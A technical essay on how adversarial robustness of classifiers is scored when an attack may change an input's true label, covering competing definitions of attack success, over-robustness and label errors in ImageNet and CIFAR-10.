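# Scoring borderline cases in adversarial robustness evaluation of classifiers

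## How a robustness score depends on the correct label

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs long used to test image classifiers, has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The makers of the dataset gave each photograph a label. To measure ordinary accuracy, an evaluator runs the classifier on photographs it was not trained on and counts how often the output matches the label.

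A robustness evaluation adds an opponent, who changes the inputs to find versions that the classifier gets wrong. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately made or altered so that a classifier mislabels it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) trace the interest in such inputs to concerns ranging from the security of classifiers that face real opponents to the limits of what classifiers learn from their training data.

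Calling a classifier's output wrong presupposes a correct label. For an unchanged photograph, this is the *original label* given in the dataset. A photograph that the opponent has changed is a new input that nobody has labelled yet. Its *true label* is the one the chosen authority (a panel of people, a test or a written policy) would give to the changed version. The two labels usually agree. When they don't, or when the authority has no clear answer, the evaluator has to decide how to score the case.

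### What the attacker may change

An unrestricted attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a ship and claim success when the classifier output "ship". Evaluators therefore fix a *perturbation set*, which contains every changed version of an input that the attacker may use.

For images, the usual rule is a distance limit. A computer stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Under the limit written 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. This is a limit on the ℓ∞ distance, which is the size of the largest single change. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and the attacker may change all of them by the full 8 at once. Other limits cap the combined size of all the changes (the ℓ2 distance) or the number of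 pixels that change (ℓ0). For text, a common measure is the number of words that the attacker replaces.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of this kind, with a limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs with many more classes. Its standard attack is AutoAttack, which runs four attack programs in sequence. An image counts as broken once any program finds a version of it that the classifier mislabels, and each program works only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

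### Two scores and their denominators

*Robust accuracy* is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Strictly, the classifier would have to be right on every version of an input in the perturbation set, but there are far too many versions to try, so evaluators run an attack and count the inputs that are still labeled correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack might have caused more errors.

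*Attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a changed version that counts as a success. The denominator usually leaves out inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, because there is little point in attacking them. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of attacked sentences, divides by the number of inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), a paper on defending classifiers that match images with text, describes another convention, in which the attacker attacks every test image, including those the classifier already got wrong.

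The attack success rate can differ by several percentage points from 100% minus the robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 with 93.6% accuracy on unchanged images and 75.28% robust accuracy. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that is about 9,360 correct outputs before the attack and 7,528 after it, so the attack broke about 1,832 images. Dividing by 9,360 gives an attack success rate of 19.6%. Subtracting the robust accuracy from 100% gives 24.7%, which includes about 640 images that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

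### The label that nobody rechecks

Let *x* be the starting input, *y* its original label, *x′* the changed version and *f(x′)* the classifier's output on *x′*. The usual calculation counts an attack as successful whenever *f(x′)* ≠ *y*. Wang and colleagues' formula for attack success rate and the standard definition of robust error that Tramèr and colleagues write out both use this comparison. They compare the output with the label of *x*, not with the true label of *x′*.

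In *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey of robustness research on text, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) state the hidden premise as *y′* = *y*, meaning that the changed input has the same correct label as the original. They warn that this can fail, either because the correct label changes or because people disagree about the changed input's label.

The shortcut is reasonable because an attack produces a new set of images for each classifier, and paying people to look at all of them is slow and expensive. If the limit is tight enough, the labels cannot change and the check wastes money. Croce and colleagues rely on limits from earlier research that were "chosen such that the true label should stay the same". This is a design goal, and testing is needed to establish whether a limit meets it.

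There is evidence that CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 sometimes no longer fit their original label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier with 73.71% robust accuracy, so it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. They then had people and GPT-4 label those images, and concluded that 727 no longer fitted the original label. The people were three members of the research team, so the number is only an estimate. But even half of it would be more than 3% of the test set, and researchers have announced records on this benchmark with smaller margins.

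An outdated label can make robust accuracy too low or too high. Suppose an attack has turned an image of a horse into one of a deer, but the label is still "horse". If the classifier outputs "deer", the usual calculation counts a correct output as an error, and robust accuracy comes out too low. If the classifier still outputs "horse", the calculation counts a wrong output as correct, and robust accuracy comes out too high. Keeping the old prediction after the true label has changed is called *over-robustness*.

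### Valid, label-changed and ambiguous examples

It helps to sort changed inputs by what people make of them, leaving the classifier's output aside.

A *valid example* still clearly has its original label. Suppose each colour value in a photograph of a frog moves by a few steps. The picture looks slightly grainy and everyone who sees it says "frog", but the classifier outputs "deer". *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a short film review that advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack CD. Replacing "film" with "films" flips a sentiment classifier from negative to positive. No reader would take the new sentence for praise, so the classifier is wrong.

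A *label-changed example* is an altered input that people now clearly assign to a different class. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten digit 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. Morris and colleagues give an example from a review, in which an automatic synonym attack turned the phrase "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's output changed from positive to negative, which the usual calculation scores as a successful attack. Morris and colleagues list the pair as a case of broken meaning and report no separate vote on its sentiment. But "baffling" and "sappy" are both complaints, so a reader who had never seen the original would most likely also call the review negative, in which case the classifier was correct.

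An *ambiguous example* is one that people label differently or cannot label at all. Some of the CIFAR-10 images in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues were ambiguous because the attack had blotted out the animal or vehicle without putting anything recognisable in its place. A possible example in text, again from Morris and colleagues, is the review "Great character interaction", which an attack changed to "Gargantuan character interaction". They classify the change as one that looks suspicious to a reader, but it is also hard to say whether gargantuan interaction is a good thing in a film, so a panel might well disagree on the label.

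Label-changed and ambiguous examples are together called *invalid examples*. Neither kind is rare. For their benchmark, Wang and colleagues asked five people to label each attacked sentence and kept it only if at least four agreed and the majority label matched the original. Among sentences that had already passed the automatic filters, around 30–40% were removed because too few people agreed, and around 20–30% because the label had changed.

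This sorting does not depend on whether the meaning has stayed the same. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label. An attacker could also edit a film review to move the plot from Paris to Rome, which changes the review's meaning but not its sentiment. What counts as a valid example therefore depends on the task.

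### Where the doubt comes from

When a panel does not confirm the original label of a changed input, the attack is only one of three possible causes.

The original label may have been doubtful before any attack, either because it was wrong or because other labels would also have been acceptable. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people on film and service reviews, some unaltered and some altered by nine word-replacement attacks. Participants matched the dataset's label on 88.78% of the unaltered texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. Each participant saw different texts in the two conditions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about 11 of the 28 percentage points of mismatch on the altered texts were not caused by the attacks.

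Images have the same problem when a photograph shows more than one thing. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), crowd workers saw attacked ImageNet photographs with the class the network now predicted, and judged whether that class was relevant to the picture. They accepted 22.01% of the predictions. Some of these may be cases where the attack failed, since the network still had 7.96% accuracy afterwards. In others, the picture did show the predicted class, as when a photograph labelled "jeep" was classified as "ambulance". Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for human studies of edited images, point out that an attacker could exploit such photographs by pushing the classifier from one acceptable label to another, which looks like a success even though both labels are acceptable. If the classifier was already wrong, the attacker could leave the photograph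 unchanged and still claim a success. Their definition of an adversarial example excludes both kinds of starting image.

The second cause, the one people usually have in mind, is that the change itself moved the input across a class boundary. The 3 that became a 5 and the baffling motorbike are both examples. Everyone would have agreed on the label before the change and might agree on a different one after it.

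The remaining cause is that the class has no sharp boundary. CIFAR-10 has separate classes for automobiles and trucks, and a pickup could reasonably fit either. The problem is often worse for text, where people who agree on what a comment means can still disagree about whether it is abusive or merely rude. Panel members can disagree about an input near such a boundary even if the label was defensible and the attack changed the input very little.

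These causes are worth separating because they need different fixes. An evaluator can catch a doubtful original label by having people look at the input before the attack. To detect a crossed boundary, the evaluator must also have people label the changed version. If the class is vague, more labels of either kind will measure the disagreement more precisely, but removing it requires a written definition of where the class ends. The causes can also combine. If a review was barely positive to begin with, replacing one word with a synonym may be enough to make readers disagree about it.

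### Ten successes, or eight, or six

In an invented example, an evaluator attacks 20 inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly. For ten of them, the attack finds a changed version for which the classifier's output differs from the original label. A panel then examines the ten changed inputs. Six still clearly belong to their original class. Two now clearly belong to another class, and the classifier assigns them to that class. The panel splits on the last two.

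The usual calculation gives ten successes, an attack success rate of 50%. This count needs no panel and is the one to compare with most published results. An evaluator who objects to penalising a classifier for correct outputs will remove the two label-changed examples, leaving eight successes, or 40% if the denominator stays at 20. (There would be a case for keeping them if the classifier had given those two inputs a third label, wrong by both the old standard and the new one.) The eight still include the two ambiguous examples, because the attack changed the output and nobody has shown the new output to be right. Nobody has shown it to be wrong either, so an evaluator who counts only demonstrated errors will drop these two as well and report six successes, or 30%.

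The classifier, the attack and the panel's votes are the same in all three counts.

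## Defining a successful attack when the true label can change

The three counts differ because each uses a different rule for when an attack succeeds. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that there is no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk, which is roughly the share of inputs on which an attacker can succeed. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the existing definitions by what they compare with the classifier's output on the changed input.

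### Four definitions of success

The symbols *x*, *y*, *x′* and *f* have the same meanings as above, and *c(x′)* is the true label of the changed version. Under each definition, the attacker succeeds on *x* by finding at least one *x′* in the perturbation set that meets that definition's condition.

Under *prediction change*, an attack succeeds if *f(x′)* ≠ *f(x)*, so the evaluator needs no labels. A classifier that assigns every input to the same class never changes its output, so it gets a perfect score, even though it is right only a tenth of the time with ten equally common classes. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) rejects consistency alone as a measure of robustness for this reason.

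Under the *corrupted instance* definition, an attack succeeds if *f(x′)* ≠ *y*, which is the usual calculation. Diochnos and colleagues use the name because, under this definition, the classifier's job is to recover the original input's label from a damaged copy. For example, a bank reading handwritten cheques needs the digit the customer wrote, even if a smudge makes a 3 look like a 5.

Under the *error region* definition, an attack succeeds if *f(x′)* ≠ *c(x′)*, meaning that the classifier is wrong about the modified input. Diochnos and colleagues argue for this definition as the default because it is the only one of the three that guarantees a misclassification.

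Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a narrower rule. They use a *base classifier* *g* to represent whoever decides the correct labels, which for photographs is human vision. A change to an input is adversarial only if *f* and *g* agree on the original input, *g*'s label stays the same after the change, and *f*'s label changes. If *f* was already wrong on the original input, they count that only in the ordinary error rate, as the SCOOTER framework also does.

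Diochnos and colleagues describe this rule as requiring the output to differ from both the original label and the true label. Their description is equivalent to the rule when there are two classes and the classifier got the original input right. With more classes, the two may differ. If an attack turns a 3 into a 5 and the classifier outputs "8", the output differs from both labels, but Suggala and colleagues' condition that *g* must not change would exclude the case.

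### A number line with one boundary

Suppose each input is a number from 0 to 10, with all values equally common. The true label is "low" below 5 and "high" from 5 upwards. A classifier has learned a slightly wrong boundary and outputs "low" below 5.5. The attacker may move a number up or down by at most 1.

The attacker can reach 5.3 from 6.2. The true label at 5.3 is still "high", but the classifier outputs "low", so the attack succeeds under all four definitions.

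The attacker can move the input from 4.8 to 5.6, which changes the output from "low" to "high". This counts as a successful attack under both the prediction-change rule and the original-label rule, even though "high" is the correct label at 5.6.

An attacker starting at 4.2 can reach at most 5.2. The classifier outputs "low" for every number in that range, so the attack fails under both of those rules. But the true label of 5.2 is "high", so the classifier's output there is wrong. Only the error-region definition counts this as a success.

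The table gives the share of all inputs on which the attacker can succeed. It also includes a perfect classifier, with its boundary at 5, and a classifier that outputs "low" for every input.

| Definition of success | Boundary at 5.5 | Boundary at 5 (perfect) | Always "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change: *f(x′)* ≠ *f(x)* | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Original label: *f(x′)* ≠ *y* | 20% | 20% | 50% |
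| True label: *f(x′)* ≠ *c(x′)* | 25% | 0% | 60% |
| Suggala and colleagues' rule | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The first two definitions do not distinguish the flawed classifier from the perfect one. They count the perfect classifier as failing on every number between 4 and 6, because an attacker can move those numbers across the true boundary, where the classifier correctly changes its label. Diochnos and colleagues note more generally that if *f* and *c* are the same function, no attacker can cause an error, yet the first two definitions may still give a large risk.

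The 25% for the flawed classifier has three parts. Numbers from 4 to 5 (10% of the total) are cases of over-robustness. The classifier gets numbers from 5 to 5.5 (5%) wrong before any attack. Suggala and colleagues would count only the numbers from 5.5 to 6.5 (10%). Their rule gives the "always low" classifier 0%, so its scores only make sense alongside ordinary accuracy, which is 50% for that classifier.

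### When the definitions agree

Diochnos and colleagues name two conditions under which the rules give the same result. The classifier must be right on the starting input, and every permitted change must keep the true label, which they call truth proximity. If truth proximity holds, *y* and *c(x′)* are the same, so the original-label rule agrees with the error-region rule. Both conditions are needed for the prediction-change rule to agree with them too.

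We can see this on the number line by removing all the starting inputs between 4 and 6. The attacker can then no longer move any remaining number across the true boundary. For the classifier with its boundary at 5.5, under all four definitions, the attacker now succeeds only on the numbers from 6 to 6.5, which make up 6.25% of the remaining inputs.

Suggala and colleagues call such a gap a *margin condition*. They consider training that minimises the ordinary error plus λ times the adversarial error, and their base classifier is the best possible one, which picks the more probable class for each input. Under their own definition, training with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the classifier yields the best possible accuracy for any value of λ. Under the original-label definition, this holds if there is a margin. Without one, training gives up accuracy to gain robustness once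 λ exceeds some value. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) similarly shows that if the true label is constant within each perturbation set, ordinary and robust training lead to the same classifier in the limit of infinite data.

To check the theory, Suggala and colleagues generated 100,000 points in two squares separated by a gap of width 2. The label was 1 for 70% of the points in one square and 30% in the other, so no classifier could get its error rate below 30%. They then trained linear classifiers against attackers of increasing reach. The error rate stayed at 30% up to a reach of 1, half the gap, and rose beyond that when λ was large. At least some of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy may therefore come from penalising classifiers for following the true label. It is hard to say how much, because they did not know whether CIFAR-10 has a margin at the limits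 that evaluators normally use.

Where truth proximity fails, the definitions can differ by far more than they do on the number line. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs that are lists of yes/no answers. The true label is positive if every answer in a certain subset is "yes", and the classifier applies the same rule to its own learned subset. They measured robustness as the average number of answers that the attacker has to flip. Under prediction change, this average is *k*/2 + 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, where *k* is the number of answers that the classifier checks. Under the error-region definition, it is at most one more than the size of the smaller subset.

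Suppose the true label is positive when 3 particular answers are all yes, but a classifier outputs "positive" only when 20 answers, including those 3, are all yes. A random list has about ten noes among the 20, and the attacker must flip all of them to change the output to "positive". Robustness is therefore about 10 flips under prediction change, and about 8.9 under the original-label rule, which counts lists the classifier already gets wrong as zero. But to make the classifier wrong, the attacker only has to turn the 3 relevant answers into yeses, which takes 1.5 flips on average. The true label is then positive, while the classifier still outputs "negative". Most of the apparent robustness under the first two definitions comes from ignoring this change in the true label. The example is plausible in this toy setting, since Diochnos and colleagues report that FIND-S, a textbook learning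 algorithm, learns rules with too many conditions for a large set of targets.

### An oracle that can decline to label

The functions *c* and *g* assign every input a class, so they cannot represent ambiguous examples. Tramèr and colleagues use a *labelling oracle*, written 𝒪, that returns either a class or ⊥. The symbol ⊥ stands for a "garbage class" of inputs that nobody can label, such as a scribble in a digit recognition test.

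The broadest definition of an adversarial example then becomes *f(x′)* ≠ 𝒪(*x′*). This would make every scribble an error, because an ordinary classifier has no garbage class to output. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by requiring the classifier to agree with the oracle only where the oracle assigns a class other than garbage.

They then define two kinds of failure. Both start from an input *x* that the classifier labels correctly, and both limit the distance between *x* and *x′* to ε. In a *sensitivity adversarial example*, the classifier's output changes (*f(x′)* ≠ *f(x)*). This definition assumes that no change within the limit alters the true label, so it omits 𝒪(*x′*).

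In an *invariance adversarial example*, the classifier's output stays the same while the oracle's label changes to another class: *f(x′)* = *f(x)*, but 𝒪(*x′*) ≠ 𝒪(*x*) and 𝒪(*x′*) ≠ ⊥. This is a label-changed example on which the classifier is over-robust. The definition also needs the distance limit, because without it an attacker who started from an 8 could submit any unaltered digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8.

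For each starting input there is a *smallest class-changing perturbation*:

ε\*(*x*) = the smallest size of Δ for which 𝒪(*x* + Δ) is neither *y* nor ⊥.

On the number line, ε\* is 0.8 for the input 4.2 and 2 for the input 3. A limit of 1 is therefore too large for the first input and smaller than necessary for the second. Most benchmarks apply one limit to every input, so both problems can occur in the same test set.

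The formula does not account for ⊥. An attack may make a digit unreadable well before turning it into a different digit. So even an evaluator who knew ε\*(*x*) for every input and kept the limit below it would rule out label-changed examples but not ambiguous ones.

### Why no simple distance fits the labels

One apparent solution is a better measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if, for any input, every other input of the same class is closer than every input of a different class. Pixel distances are far from aligned. As an example, they show a photograph of a goldfinch and two altered versions at the same ℓ2 distance from it. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise too faint to see.

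With a misaligned distance, some input of another class lies closer to *x* than some input of the same class. A limit small enough to exclude the closer input also excludes the farther one, so the evaluation would miss any failure on that same-class input. If the limit is large enough to include the input of the other class, a classifier that is robust up to that limit will give that input the same label as *x*, which is wrong.

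Their lemma is that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Someone with an aligned distance can build a perfect classifier by choosing one example of each class and giving each new input the class of the nearest example. The nearest example always has the correct class, because an aligned distance puts every input closer to everything in its own class than to anything outside it. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier puts them in the same class and 1 if it doesn't.

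The lemma is less of a problem for everyday practice than it may seem. Alignment is a strict requirement, since every photograph of a horse would have to be closer to every other photograph of a horse than to any photograph of a deer. An evaluator needs only a region around each starting input in which the label does not change, and a small enough pixel limit may well provide one. The lemma implies that finding a distance limit that admits all the valid examples and none of the invalid ones would require solving the whole classification task.

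The usual test can fail to reveal that a limit is too large, because an over-robust classifier can do very well on it. Tramèr and colleagues construct a case in which each input has a first feature of +½ or −½, whose sign determines the true label, and a second feature of +1 or −1. The two signs nearly always match in the collected data. One classifier uses only the second feature. An attacker who may shift each feature by up to 0.99 can never flip that feature's sign, so robust accuracy against the original labels stays very high (about 99% for one choice of the constants). But the same attacker can always flip the sign of the first feature, which changes the true label. The classifier's accuracy is 0% when measured against the true labels of the changed inputs. Tramèr and colleagues found the same weakness in real digit classifiers in their study with human labellers.

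### Measuring over-robustness where the boundary is known

To measure over-robustness, an evaluator has to know where the true class changes. This is hard to judge in graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges, such as the users of a social network and the links between them. A graph neural network classifies each node using the node's own features and those of its neighbours, and the attacker adds or removes edges. Evaluators normally limit how many edges the attacker can change, but nobody can look at a large graph and tell whether a node with three new neighbours still belongs to its old class. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) generated their own graphs so that they could compute where the class changes.

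Gosch and colleagues adopt the base classifier from Suggala and colleagues and call it a *reference classifier*. A changed graph is adversarial only if the reference classifier still gives the node its original class, which in effect ends the perturbation set at the class boundary. They also define *over-robust examples*, which Suggala and colleagues had not considered. A graph is an over-robust example if the reference classifier changes its prediction but the tested classifier, which was initially correct, does not. A classifier that always predicts the same class has no adversarial examples by this definition, but it is over-robust wherever the class changes.

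Gosch and colleagues use a random process to generate graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes have a 0.63% chance of sharing an edge if they belong to the same class and a 0.15% chance if they don't, so a typical node has about three neighbours from its own class and fewer than one from the other. A parameter *K* sets how far apart the features of the two classes are. Because they know the process, they can compute the best possible classifier and use it as the reference. At *K* = 1, this classifier gets 68.4% of nodes right from features alone and 91.7% when it also uses the edges. For each value of *K*, they generated ten graphs and added 1,000 new nodes to each, one at a time, as test cases.

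To find over-robust examples, they connected each test node to the nodes of the other class whose features were most like its own. This changes the true class as quickly as connecting it to any other nodes of that class would, but the similar features make the neural network less likely to change its output. At *K* = 1, one new edge changed the true class of 9.1% of the test nodes, two changed 25.7% and four changed 66.6%. When the attacker could add two more edges than the node already had, the figure was 99.4%. Attack budgets of this size are common in research on graphs but are clearly too large for data like these.

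Next, they measured how much of the classifiers' apparent robustness lay beyond the class boundary. Let *R(f)* be the average number of edge changes that a classifier withstands when the evaluator keeps the original label, divided by the node's number of edges. Let *R(f, g)* be the same average when the count stops at the point where the reference classifier changes its answer. The over-robust share is

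1 − *R(f, g)* / *R(f)*.

If a classifier appears to withstand changes to 80% of a node's edges but the node's true class changes at 60%, a quarter of the classifier's measured robustness is over-robustness.

For a graph convolutional network, a standard design, the share was 30.3% at *K* = 0.5 when the attacker could make as many changes as the node had edges. Combining the network with label propagation, which passes the known labels of neighbouring nodes along the edges, lowered the share to 20.9% without reducing accuracy. A network that ignores edges is unaffected by such an attack, so its share is the maximum measurable. At *K* = 0.1 that maximum was 43%, and all the graph neural networks came close to it.

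These percentages depend on the attack. Gosch and colleagues chose a weak one, so more of the measured robustness lies past the point where the true label changes. With Nettack, which is designed to fool the classifier, the share for the same network at *K* = 0.5 was much smaller, but 11.4% of the measured robustness was still a defect.

The random process that generates a real graph is unknown, so Gosch and colleagues had no reference classifier for Cora-ML, a network of research papers and their citations. They could only measure how many edge changes each prediction survived. For papers with a single edge, the median was more than ten. They conjecture that the quarter of predictions that survived the most changes are over-robust, which seems likely.

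### Letting the classifier follow the label

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, changed the training target instead of the perturbation set. They work with probabilities. Suppose 90% of people would label an image "3" and 10% "5", and that after a small change the split is 60 to 40. The usual robust error compares the classifier's probabilities on the changed image with the original 90 to 10, and penalises a classifier that has become less certain, as people have. Pang and colleagues compare them with the 60 to 40. Their name for the result is SCORE, short for self-consistent robust error. In symbols, where *p* is the true distribution of labels and *q* the classifier's, the two errors are the averages over *x* of

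usual: the largest value of KL( *p*(·|*x*) ‖ *q*(·|*x′*) ) over all permitted *x′*;

SCORE: the largest value of KL( *p*(·|*x′*) ‖ *q*(·|*x′*) ) over all permitted *x′*.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Under the usual error, a classifier that reproduces the true probabilities exactly is generally not the optimum, which Pang and colleagues call a paradox. SCORE makes that classifier the optimum. They demonstrated this on single-number inputs, each of which an attacker could move by up to 1. After 60,000 training examples, the classifier trained with SCORE nearly matched the true probabilities, while the one trained with the usual error had not converged to them.

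In that demonstration, Pang and colleagues knew the true probabilities at every point, but real datasets have only one label per image and no information about the images in between. Training with SCORE directly would also require knowing how the true probabilities change as the pixels change, and when they tried to estimate this, the estimates were too noisy to be useful.

They fell back on a bound. If one replaces KL with a true distance, the triangle inequality gives

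SCORE ≤ usual error + *C*,

where *C* measures how much the true probabilities vary within the perturbation set. *C* does not depend on the classifier, so reducing the usual error also reduces the upper limit on SCORE. This works only up to a point. Once the usual error falls below *C*, the classifier varies less than the truth does, and reducing the error further makes SCORE worse. In a demonstration with known probabilities, *C* was about 0.12 and SCORE began to rise at about that point. Nobody can compute *C* exactly for real images.

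For real images, Pang and colleagues made a modest practical change by training with a squared error in place of KL. On CIFAR-10, for one network design, this raised accuracy on unchanged images from 85.97% to 88.61% and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 60.73% to 61.04%.

Those robust accuracies use the original labels. For evaluation, Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label stays the same throughout the perturbation set, even if its probability changes. Under this assumption, the pass-or-fail version of SCORE, which is the error-region definition, is identical to the usual calculation. Their results therefore support letting a classifier become less certain as an image becomes less clear, but Pang and colleagues did not test a classifier that switches class because the true label has switched. That test would need true labels for the changed images. The attack would also have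 to search for images on which the classifier and people disagree, which requires some way to predict how people would label them.

### The case for keeping the original label

Scoring against the original label is reproducible, as well as inexpensive and comparable with published results. Two laboratories that run the same attack on the same classifier with the same settings should get nearly the same score, while two panels might not. Theorists still use the original-label rule or close variants of it. For example, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) assigns a penalty whenever an attacker can move a point into the opposite class. The bank with the smudged cheque also wants the original label, although no classifier can recover a digit if the image retains no trace of it.

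The best reply seems to come from Diochnos and colleagues, who separate the definition of robustness from the method of estimating it. An evaluator can define success by the true label and still use the original label to estimate it with less work. The estimate is good when the permitted changes don't alter the true label, which the evaluator can check on a sample. If they do alter it, reproducibility doesn't make the estimate correct, because everyone who repeats the calculation will repeat the same error.

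Scores that ignore changes in the true label can still be useful for ranking classifiers. On synthetic graphs, Gosch and colleagues found that classifiers ranked the same under strong attacks whether or not the evaluation accounted for changed labels. Under weak attacks, accounting for them could change the ranking significantly. These results may not carry over to photographs or text. They also don't support claims about a single classifier, such as that it withstands 75% of attacks. Those claims should become less reliable as classifiers improve, because better training can remove genuine failures but not the penalty for following a label that has changed. In the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, more than a quarter of the remaining failures involved images that no longer fitted their original label.

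Having people check the successes of an ordinary attack solves only part of this problem. On the number line, an attack that starts from 5.7 might return 4.8, where the classifier correctly outputs "low". A panel would reject that success, although the attacker could have used 5.3, where the classifier is wrong. So when a panel rejects an example, the evaluator should run the attack again before recording a pass. From 4.2, the ordinary attack returns nothing, so the panel never learns that the classifier is wrong at 5.2. Finding such errors requires a different attack, which moves the input across the true boundary while keeping the classifier's output the same. Tramèr and colleagues wrote programs to do this for handwritten digits, but editing the images by hand worked better.

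## Choosing starting inputs whose labels are clear

The evaluator's first practical choice is which inputs to attack, because a doubtful original label can produce a false success.

If an image's label is wrong or incomplete, an attack can change a classifier's output from that label to a correct one. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, a relabelling study by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), includes two examples from ImageNet. One photograph was originally labelled "pier" but shows a suspension bridge, so an attack that changes the output from "pier" to "suspension bridge" corrects a mistake. Another is labelled "computer mouse" but also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and several other objects with their own ImageNet classes, so "desk" would also be correct.

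The usual precaution is to attack only inputs that the classifier labels correctly, meaning that its output matches the dataset label. This removes the bridge if the classifier calls it a bridge, but keeps it if the classifier has learned to repeat the dataset's mistake. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of ImageNet validation labels are wrong. It also reports that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, misses about a quarter of the images, and that 28% of those have a wrong label. So of every 100 images, about 11 are mislabelled, and ResNet-50 misses 7 of them. The other 4 are among the 75 images where its output matches the dataset, so between 5% and 6% of the images kept for the attack still have a wrong label.

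### What relabelling found in ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators and gave each of them groups of related classes, so that nobody had to keep all 1,000 ImageNet classes in mind. The annotators drew a box around every object that a person would notice within about five seconds. At first they tried to label everything visible, but then the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class.

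Guo used these new labels to calculate his 11.1% figure, and found that another 30% of the images had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. That leaves about 59% of the images, or roughly 29,000, with a correct label and no competing label.

Other relabelling projects give different numbers. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced the ReaL labels, which people made by accepting or rejecting classes that classifiers had proposed. Judging by those labels, Guo reports that 15.7% of the original labels are wrong. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) uses ReaL to estimate that about 16% of the images have several valid labels, half the share that Volkov and colleagues found. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 of the classes, reports a share of roughly 40%.

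Much of this spread probably comes from the instructions, since the number of labels depends on how small or incidental an object can be and still be labeled. But the projects also disagree about the original label. Guo found that ReaL and the new labels agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. The remaining 14% is more than the share of labels that Volkov and colleagues consider wrong. An evaluator who wants clear starting images would do better to keep those whose original label is right according to both ReaL and the new labels than to rely on either one alone.

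Untrained people can't choose among 1,000 classes, so *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), which relabelled 10,000 of the images, gave its annotators a short list of candidates. Volkov and colleagues showed their annotators a classifier's top 20 predictions for each image, and acknowledge that this may have influenced the annotators' choices. This is a problem for a robustness evaluation, because the labels should be independent of the kind of system under test.

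CIFAR-10's labels are much cleaner. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human votes for each of the 10,000 test images. Guo reports that the most common vote differs from the original label for only 0.8% of them, or about 80 images. Bartoldson and colleagues report that 727 attacked images no longer fitted their labels. Even if those 727 included all 80 images, wrong original labels would explain only about a ninth of them.

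The 0.8% is based only on which class won the vote. A pickup image with 26 votes for "automobile" and 24 for "truck" would count as correctly labelled if its dataset label were "automobile", but it would make a poor starting image. An evaluator can use the full vote shares to find such images before any attack, without collecting more labels.

### Why hard images are often mislabelled

When classifiers do very well on a test set, researchers often build a harder one from the images that current classifiers get wrong. The harder set can include images that the classifiers got right but that were mislabeled, which makes it a less reliable source of starting points for an attack than it may seem.

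All 66 classifiers in Guo's main comparison failed on 1,892 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Among those whose labels the annotators could settle, 61% had a wrong label and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled photographs of a single object, which is what the builder of a hard test set wants.

He relates the quantities by

θ = π*c* / *f*,

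where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, *f* the share of images that survive the filter, *c* the share of wrongly labelled images that survive it, and θ the share of wrong labels among the survivors. With π = 11.1%, *f* = 3.8% and θ = 61%, *c* comes to about 21%. The same calculation for correctly labelled images gives 1.7%. A mislabelled image was therefore about twelve times as likely to survive the filter.

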